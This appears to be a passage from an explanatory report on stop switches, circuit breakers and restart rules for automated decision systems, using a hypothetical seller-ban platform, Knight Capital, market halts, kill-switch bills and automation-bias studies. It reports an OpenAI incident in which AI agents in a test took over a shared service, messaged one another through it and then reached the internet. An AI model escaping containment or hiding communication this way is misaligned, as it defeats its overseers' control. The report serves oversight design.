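Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a quicker limit based on blocked actions. In its auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier reviews most commands that could do damage, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. Claude Code then asks the user for approval again, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users cannot change either number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the limits as a fallback for when the agent can't make progress.

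This is close to a move from action to advice, and it depends on somebody being there. When Claude Code runs unattended and cannot ask for approval, it still refuses each blocked action but keeps working no matter how many are blocked. The limit also counts only actions that the classifier blocks, so harmful actions that it wrongly approves do not count toward a pause. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which suggests that many of the pauses are false alarms.

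### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million because its order software had no such automatic limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what happened in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The code still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much of the order had been filled, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

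In late July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders.

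In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares in other stocks. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff did notice positions growing in an account that collected unmatched trades. That account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

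If Knight's positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in about one second. A breaker tied to that limit would have stopped nearly all of the loss. Knight knew how to build one, since it already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. The SEC also suggests a simpler control that compares the orders leaving the software with those that entered it. On the example platform, the execution software could likewise refuse any ban command that doesn't match exactly one open case.

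In one attempt at repair, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too. Knight stayed connected to the market throughout because it had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system. Restoring an earlier version is often the right repair, but the example platform should freeze the bans before anyone tries it.

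Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits.

### When halts make matters worse

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, with mixed results. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes the one for single US stocks. Each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes reach the edge of the band and don't return within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute trading pause for all markets. Trading restarts with an auction.

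On 24 August 2015 this mechanism halted trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. Such a fund's price should follow the value of the shares it owns. But other safeguards had delayed the opening of nearly half of those shares on the New York Stock Exchange that morning, so traders had to guess what the funds were worth. These delays probably helped to trigger the halts.

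According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 index was already down more than 5% before the market opened, so the halts did not start the trouble. Delayed openings do not fully explain the price swings either, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung widely even though those shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' pauses to a surge in trading as people willing to take the other side withdrew.

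The evidence that the restarts went badly is better. A speaker in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* complained that five minutes was too short for prices to settle, so some funds were soon halted again. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many such funds, limited how far the price could move in a restart auction. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that these auctions left many orders unfilled and the restrictions slowed the funds' recovery. The ICI, a trade body for investment funds, suspected that differences between the exchanges' restart rules had added to the volatility.

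China's experience was worse. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large stocks halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The breaker shut the market on 4 January and again on 7 January. DW reports that on 7 January prices reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, and analysts said its limits were too low and too close together. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

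Traders may also rush to sell before a halt locks them in, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker. In the model, investors who expect a halt don't want to hold shares they can't sell, so the price has to fall further before anyone will buy. The model was broadly consistent with trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, when prices became more volatile as the market approached the limit. Overall, a breaker could leave investors better or worse off. A halt does more harm when people trade mainly to share risks and more good when they are speculating irrationally.

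The futures data are inconclusive because the market usually approaches its limit on days with exceptionally bad news, when prices would be volatile anyway. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) notes that researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect exists. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that the prices of individual Chinese stocks calmed down as they neared their daily limits, which is the opposite of the magnet effect.

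The magnet effect mostly doesn't carry over to ban software, because faulty software doesn't speed up as it nears a limit. But a fraud ring that knew the limit was 75 could sacrifice 40 cheap accounts within an hour to freeze the platform's automatic bans. The ring would gain little as long as the safe state still blocked new listings from suspected accounts, but the risk is a good reason to keep the exact limit secret.

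*Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022), by an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, raises a more basic objection. Modern systems are designed to keep serving some users when part of the system fails, but breakers "turn partial failures into complete failures". Brooker describes a database split across three machines, which hold the names from A to H, I to R and S to Z. If the first machine is overloaded, requests for Aaron fail while those for Jane and Tracy succeed. A breaker that treats the database as one unit can either trip, which cuts off Jane and Tracy as well, or stay closed, which helps no one.

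If the software on the example platform misreads identity documents from one country, a breaker that covers all bans also stops justified bans in other countries.

### Narrower scope, gradual limits and better restarts

A narrower breaker answers much of Brooker's objection. He doubts that a program calling a database can have enough information about the database's inner workings to predict which requests will fail. The example platform has more information because it runs its own software and records the server, model version and data feed behind each decision. It can keep separate counts for each of these and for each country, and stop only the part that has gone wrong. At Knight, a per-server limit could have stopped the eighth server and left the other seven running.

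Each extra count adds another chance of a false alarm. If the platform keeps 50 counts and each has a 0.1% chance of tripping by accident on a given day, one of them will trip about every 20 days. That seems tolerable when each trip stops only a small part of the system. The platform should keep the class-wide limit as well, for faults that spread across every country and server.

Limits can also take effect gradually. Slack's *Circuit breakers* describes how the company's engineers defer or drop some requests in the system that tests and releases their code. The example platform could similarly let its software keep removing spam at the normal rate and send only the excess to the safe state. This works badly for bans, because a cap of 60 an hour would still allow up to 1,440 wrongful bans a day.

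A short delay suits bans better. The 15-second stage in the US stock rules serves this purpose, and Moise and Flaherty found that most price moves that reached the edge of the band reversed within those 15 seconds, though they caution that the exchanges did not classify these events consistently. Suppose the example platform made each ban wait five minutes before it took effect, and counted bans as they entered the queue. In the surge of 120 a minute, the lower limit would trip after 19 seconds, and the platform could cancel all 38 wrongful bans before any seller lost an account. At 375 bans an hour, about nine would take effect instead of 38. The delay also gives real fraudsters five more minutes, but that usually does much less harm than a wrongful ban.

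Early warnings help only with slow faults. If the platform alerts an operator at 60 bans and stops the software at 75, the stop comes 12 minutes after the alert when the total rate is 113 an hour. That gives the operator time to look. In the fast surge, the stop comes less than eight seconds after the alert. China's limits had the same weakness on 7 January, when trading lasted only one minute between the restart and the final stop.

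In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen advises setting wider limits where prices normally move more, and looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working rather than relying on price alone. The US market-wide breaker tripped four times in ten days in March 2020, although he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction. For bans, a more direct sign than volume might be a sudden rise in bans of old accounts with years of completed sales. The runaway job in the example would trip a limit based on that sign, but banning a ring of new fraudulent accounts would not.

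The US exchanges responded to August 2015 mainly by changing how trading restarts. Previously, if the main exchange could not reopen a stock within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it. In January 2017 the SEC approved a change that makes a pause last until the main exchange has reopened the stock (Federal Register, 2017). The other exchanges must also wait for new price bands, according to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*. If a reopening auction fails, the main exchange extends the pause and widens the permitted price range every five minutes until buyers and sellers can trade.

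The example platform can apply the same principle by making a restart depend on conditions rather than elapsed time. All ten servers should stay stopped until they have the same new settings and someone has found the cause of the extra bans. If each server restarted on its own timer, one that still had the fault could start banning sellers again while engineers were repairing the rest.

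## Who may stop the system, and who may restart it

Many faults never trip a circuit breaker, and after one trips, somebody has to judge whether it is safe to restart the system. The platform therefore has to decide in advance who may press each switch and who may release it.

An automatic rule is fastest, but it reacts only to what it counts. Any reviewer or operator can notice things that no rule counts, such as three consecutive bans of sellers with spotless records. An on-call lead, the manager on duty for emergencies, understands the consequences better, but staff have to reach that person first. A committee can weigh the interests of several departments but takes time to assemble. If assembling it takes two hours while half of all bans are wrongful, the software wrongly bans about 38 more sellers. An outside authority can force an organisation to stop a system that it refuses to stop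 itself. But the authority often learns of a fault late, and it may order a stop that no existing switch can carry out, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Why a restart needs more authority

As with demotion and promotion, stopping the bans needlessly mostly adds reviewing work, but a mistaken restart closes honest sellers' accounts, probably when staff believe the danger is over. Staff usually also have more time to gather evidence before a restart than before a stop. One person should therefore be able to stop the bans, but restarting them should require both an engineer who can explain what went wrong and someone who neither built the repair nor is responsible for the backlog.

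A technical report by OpenAI on its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a restart can go wrong. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning by AI agents in a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet through another flaw in the same service.

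Nobody at OpenAI knew about that flaw. But in May an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages through the service, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant this was. In a restart review that included that team, someone might have asked why agents kept returning to the service. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system and approve restoring it.

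### Stopping before the facts are known

An operator who sees a suspicious run of bans usually can't tell at once whether the software is faulty. Waiting for proof may let wrongful bans continue, while stopping delays cases that may be sound. The platform should stop the class when:

probability of a real fault × harm avoided > cost of delay

Suppose engineers need four hours to confirm a fault. At 37.5 bans an hour, the software would issue 150 in that time. If the fault is real, half of them (75) are wrongful. Normally 5% would be, or 7.5, so a stop prevents 67.5 extra wrongful bans. If a wrongful ban costs 50 units of harm and a delayed case costs 5:

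harm avoided = 67.5 × 50 = 3,375

cost of delay = 150 × 5 = 750

break-even probability = 750 ÷ 3,375 = 22%

The operator should therefore stop the bans even if the alarm is probably false, as long as the chance of a real fault is above 22%. The units are a matter of judgement, but only their ratio affects the result. The number of bans and the length of the investigation cancel out, provided the cost of delaying a case stays the same:

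break-even probability = cost of a delayed case ÷ (extra share of wrongful bans × cost of a wrongful ban)

| Situation | Wrongful share if the fault is real | Cost of a delayed case | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 50% | 5 | 22% |
| A runaway job bans only honest sellers | 100% | 5 | 11% |
| The model has become somewhat worse | 20% | 5 | 67% |
| Reviewers are overloaded and cases wait for days | 50% | 10 | 44% |

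Staff who suspect only a modest decline should usually order an audit before stopping anything. The last row is a reason to be more careful with a global freeze, which sends reviewers far more cases than they can handle.

The platform can use its records to estimate the probability that an alarm is real. If three of the last ten alarms of one kind were real, the next one has roughly a 30% chance of being real, and the operator should stop the bans immediately. Managers should do this calculation beforehand and write "stop" next to that alarm in the instructions, so that nobody has to do it at night.

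When an alarm is less reliable, a quick check can help the operator decide whether to stop the bans. Suppose only one in ten alarms of another kind is real. A reviewer rechecks five recent bans chosen at random, which takes about 25 minutes. If all five were right, the probability of a real fault falls to 0.4%. If one was wrongful, it is about 8%, and if two were, it rises to 62%. The operator should stop the bans if at least two of the five were wrongful. At the ordinary rate, the software issues about 15 more bans during the check, which is acceptable, but in a surge it would issue too many.

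### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule in August 2026 that requires staff to justify continuing an activity rather than stopping it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors examine what its models do during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

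The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, for example to run code. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Pausing whenever staff can't rule out a fault implies that a pause is worthwhile even when a fault is very unlikely. That makes sense when an agent might break into another company's systems and a false alarm mainly wastes computing time. On 19 July, before the rule existed, OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37. Under the new rule, a highest-priority alert at 12:03 would have led to a pause by about 12:33 unless staff had ruled out a fault.

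OpenAI aims to alert the teams within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning, and the teams' own 30 minutes start only when they receive the alert. OpenAI doesn't say which team decides if they disagree, and the research team may be reluctant to interrupt its own work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the teams must pause immediately when their 30 minutes run out, which is firmer than OpenAI's own wording. An automatic pause at the deadline would remove the doubt about whether the system stops.

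OpenAI has made a restart depend on conditions rather than a deadline. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and later wrote that it restarted the run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

### Protecting the person who stops

Even if every operator follows the 22% rule perfectly, up to 78% of the stops made just above the threshold will be needless. An operator who expects blame for these will wait for stronger evidence. Suppose she counts the blame as another 750 units of loss whenever she stops the system for a false alarm. Her break-even point then satisfies *p* × 3,375 = 750 + (1 − *p*) × 750, which raises it from 22% to 36%.

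The platform should therefore promise in writing that it will not discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith. The person who stops the bans should record a one-line reason at the time, and any review should judge the decision on what that person knew then. If one alarm keeps causing needless stops, engineers should repair it.

This protection should also cover reviewers who work for an outside contractor. According to CalMatters, a panel advising California's governor found a similar gap in the state's protections for AI whistleblowers and wants to extend them to contractors and former employees.

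Protecting reviewers' jobs may not be enough to get them to stop the system. The riders at Davis station wouldn't have risked their jobs by pressing the escalator's stop button, but they still didn't press it. Every reviewer should press the real switch during a drill.

### Needless and malicious stops

The more people who can stop the bans, the more often someone will stop them by mistake. Suppose 50 people have access and each stops the bans needlessly once every two years. If each of those 25 stops a year lasts four hours, together they cause 18,750 units of harm. Suppose also that wide access lets the platform catch four real faults a year an hour earlier, which prevents about 3,400 units of harm. On those figures, wide access does more harm than good. But if the people on call can check and undo a needless stop within half an hour, the 25 stops cause only about 2,300 units of harm, and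 wide access is worth having.

The risk of a malicious stop depends on what someone could gain from it. A fraud ring gains little from a freeze on bans, but it might bribe a reviewer to freeze payout holds so that stolen money is released. The right to stop a class of decisions should therefore depend on the size of the class, how much work the reviewers can take on, and who would profit from the stop.

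| What to stop | Automatic decisions a day | Who may stop it | Who may restart it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One seller's ban | 1 | Any reviewer | A second reviewer |
| Permanent bans | 900 | Any reviewer or operator, or an automatic rule | The on-call lead and an engineer |
| Spam removals | 5,400 | The on-call lead or an automatic rule | The on-call lead and an engineer |
| Payout holds | 2,700 | The on-call lead or an automatic rule; a payments manager checks within 24 hours | A payments manager and an engineer |
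| A shared model version, data feed or threshold file | Up to 9,000 | The on-call engineer | The on-call lead and a second engineer |
| Everything | 9,000 | The on-call lead | The head of operations and an engineer, one class at a time |

One person can impose even the global freeze, because a fault that affects every class leaves no time to find a second person. The on-call lead should then call the head of operations at once. The freeze should not expire on its own, and neither should a tripped breaker on bans. If someone stops the software that places payout holds and no payments manager checks that decision in time, the platform should extend the 24-hour holds rather than pay out or restart the software.

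Renting a model brings in the vendor as another party. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to use the kill switch when AI is part of business software. Both need a switch, because the vendor can cut off a dangerous model for all its customers, while the platform can block its own execution software without asking anybody. The contract should not make the platform wait for the vendor's permission to stop a ban.

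### Kill functions in trading rules

European law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. It must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader, trading desk or client behind each order, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone.

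The regulation also requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, always have either direct access to the switch or direct contact with somebody who does. This gives people outside the trading desk a quick way to stop the trading. On the example platform, the staff who handle appeals should also be able to stop the software, because they see wrongful bans early and have no stake in how many bans it issues.

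The American rule that Knight Capital broke, Rule 15c3-5, relies more on automatic limits. A broker's controls must reject orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be errors. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch or specify who may use one.

The European switch can stop a fault that nobody foresaw, but someone has to notice the fault first. The American limits work even if nobody has noticed a fault, but they only stop faults that cross a threshold. Both rules apply only to financial markets, but the example platform needs both kinds of control.

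### Stops that the law requires

Three measures deal with stops in AI systems more generally. Only the European one is law, and its stop duties don't apply yet.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Systems covered | Example platform covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(5) | Law; these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Listed high-risk uses, and AI in certain regulated products | Probably not |
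| H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | The most expensive models, if they earn enough | Only through a vendor |
| California's recommendations | Proposals without legal force | Models from large developers that pose catastrophic risks | Only through a vendor |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating ordinary decision software. Article 14 requires the makers of a high-risk system to let the people overseeing it disregard or reverse its output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 26(5), these organisations must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority if they have reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may endanger people's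 health, safety or fundamental rights.

The word "may" sets a low threshold for stopping the system, which fits the break-even calculation when potential harm is large. The article doesn't say what an organisation must establish before resuming use, so each organisation needs its own restart rule.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes software that decides on public benefits, assesses people's creditworthiness, or helps decide whom to hire or dismiss. A benefits agency that refuses claims automatically would be covered, and a delivery company whose software dismisses couriers probably would be too. The list doesn't mention bans of marketplace sellers, and its entry on creditworthiness excludes fraud detection.

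The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) targets much larger systems. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million, and if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off all its users, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use.

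The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and loss of control. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

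The U.S. House of Representatives recorded the bill's introduction on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and that its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on what a final AI law should contain.

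California's plan would give state officials a similar power. Governor Gavin Newsom announced it on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), about two years after he vetoed a bill requiring kill switches (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026). CalMatters reports that the state would step in when a company refused to contain its system. Large developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

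According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before issuing an order. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger has passed. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

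Legislators could begin proposing bills on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly. Current state law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage.

### Objections about trigger, scope and abuse

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what gets shut off and when that is justified. H.R. 9917 answers the first question, but it defines the loss of control that triggers a shutdown both too widely and too narrowly. The definition includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe a fairly ordinary malfunction. Yet it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed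 two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test, so it might not have counted.

The bill guards against a wide trigger by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident. The department must also consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. California's trigger is better in one respect, because officials could act before the harm occurred. "Compelling evidence" is a much higher standard than a break-even calculation would set for a catastrophe, but a high standard is reasonable if officials might misuse the power.

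Critics also doubt that a shutdown would stop the danger. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that if one company's model goes offline, the program that runs an agent can switch to another company's. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says that AI also runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and somebody would have to find it all.

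Cutting off one model is still useful if it has abilities the others lack. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that nearly all current AI systems run in third-party data centres, where they are simple to shut down. But an order to the developer would not stop copies that other people run on their own machines.

The objection about abuse is harder to answer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that H.R. 9917 is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI replies in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down a dangerous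 model.

The government already has a cruder power in export controls. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that these controls let officials shut down leading models without any coherent standard for when to do so. H.R. 9917 would at least require a defined incident and a report to Congress.

The bill's safeguards after an order are weak, though. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force, and if the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives orders no expiry date and sets no test for lifting them. California's proposal includes such a test and would let a developer ask a court to suspend the order temporarily.

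Leaving the switch with the companies would keep the government from abusing it. A rival bill by Senator John Kennedy would mostly leave it with them, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). But the article notes that firms competing to build the most powerful models would then control the last safeguard. California's approach seems the better compromise, because the company acts first and the state steps in only if the company refuses.

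Any of these American proposals could still affect the example platform if its ban software relied on a rented frontier model. An order to the vendor might stop the software without warning, which would drop the bans to the level *off* and leave reviewers with no scores to use. H.R. 9917 would require the vendor to tell its customers as soon as practicable, but not necessarily in advance. The platform should rehearse such a stop in its drills and decide beforehand whether it could switch to an older model that it runs itself.

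## Whether to freeze the action only or the advice as well

When an operator stops the bans with the platform's own switch, the platform can move the class to advice mode, which keeps the ticket seller's score of 0.97 on the reviewer's screen, or to shadow mode, which hides it. If a vendor withdraws a rented model, the platform has no such choice, because the reviewers lose the model's scores.

The right choice depends mostly on where the fault is. If the model's scores are sound and something went wrong afterwards, hiding them deprives reviewers of useful information. If the scores themselves may be wrong, reviewers who see them will accept some of the bad ones, and experiments on doctors suggest they will accept many.

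### The argument for keeping the advice

The argument for freezing only the action rests on four claims. The software can no longer act on its own, so a wrong recommendation does no harm unless a person accepts it. Reviewers are busiest during a freeze, and advice lets them work faster. Operators will order a stop sooner if it is less disruptive. And while the software keeps producing outputs, engineers can see whether the fault is still there.

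Engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), stopped an automatic action in a similar way on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that part of the outage affected load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. A separate system regularly checks the servers and removes any that fail from service. If too many checks fail, it can also move traffic away from a whole zone of data centres, which is called failover. That morning the system was checking new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the checks. Failovers then removed so much capacity that some customers' applications had trouble connecting.

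AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Pacific time. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy servers back and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m.

Here a failed check counts as advice and a failover counts as action. AWS does not state whether the checks kept running after 9:36, but they probably did, since the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Amazon apologizes for major AWS outage in US East 1 region* (2025) lists them as recovered at 9:38. Their results had been unreliable for hours, so they were a poor guide to which servers to remove. After 9:36 the results would mainly have been useful for showing when the fault had ended, and engineers can learn that without showing them to anyone who has to act on them. The outage is a good example of why to freeze an action, but it gives little reason to keep displaying the advice.

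AWS went further with the software that had started the outage. The DNS Planner draws up plans for directing traffic to a database service, and the DNS Enactor applies them. Several Enactors run at once. A delayed Enactor overwrote a new plan with an old one, and another then deleted the old plan, which left the database without an address. The bug was in how the Enactors applied and deleted plans, yet AWS disabled both programs worldwide until it could fix the bug. Disabling the Planner as well makes sense if nobody was going to apply its plans by hand, because its advice would have gone unused.

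### How often people accept wrong advice

A person who reviews a system's recommendations before they take effect is a safeguard only if that person rejects the bad ones. People who rely on software often accept them, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for automation bias in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical resources. The researchers offered half the physicians error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know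 which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

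These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with correct advice. If the whole drop came from the other three, the flawed advice lowered the average there by about 37 points, and the physicians missed roughly four in ten of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. The effect on those who read the advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

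The trial was small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover only 44. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice. A platform choosing between advice and shadow mode needs to know whether wrong advice is worse than none, and the trial can't show this because it had no group without advice.

A simulated study of 223 health professionals compared decisions made with and without advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

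Experience only partly protects people against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with invented suggestions attributed to a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long, so these results don't predict what would happen in a hospital. They may be more relevant to a freeze, when the software really could be wrong that often.

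Unlike these doctors, reviewers in a freeze know that something has gone wrong, and a warning might make them more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of this idea, in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 and one group received a two-part nudge to help them match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice. But in an unexplained fault nobody knows how good the advice is, so the platform can only tell reviewers to distrust all of it. If they do, there is little point in showing it to them.

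Suppose a reviewer on the example platform accepts 40% of wrongful recommendations to ban a seller, roughly the rate Qazi's trial implies. Without the recommendations, the reviewer would ban 10% of the same sellers, since unaided reviewers in the audit example recognised 90% of wrongful bans.

### Speed, early stops and monitoring

Those two percentages also affect the other reasons for keeping the advice. In the example, advice cuts the time per case from about five minutes to just over three. Reviewers may save some of that time by looking up fewer facts, but they probably save some by checking less. *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer to software more when its output is hard to verify, and a reviewer with a long queue has less time to verify it.

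Good advice also does not always improve decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The platform's team can decide all the bans without advice, so the speed gained from advice matters mainly for payout holds and spam.

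The earlier break-even calculation can test the claim that a cheaper stop is worth ordering sooner. It put the threshold at 22%, with 5 units of harm for a delayed case, 50 for a wrongful ban and a fault that made an extra 45% of bans wrongful, but it ignored reviewers' own mistakes. Unaided reviewers prevent 90% of the extra wrongful bans, while reviewers with advice prevent only 60%. Suppose the advice also cuts the cost of delay by a third, in line with the reviewing time:

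break-even probability without advice = 5 ÷ (0.45 × 50 × 0.9) = 25%

break-even probability with advice = 3.33 ÷ (0.45 × 50 × 0.6) = 25%

Keeping the advice makes a stop a third less disruptive, but the stop also prevents a third less harm, so the two effects cancel out. Keeping the advice would justify an earlier stop if reviewers accepted fewer than 40% of wrong recommendations, but the operator would need stronger evidence before stopping the system if they accepted more. Operators may not reason like this, and some will hesitate over any stop that leaves their colleagues without help. The platform can reduce that reluctance by making the advice quick to restore once someone has checked it.

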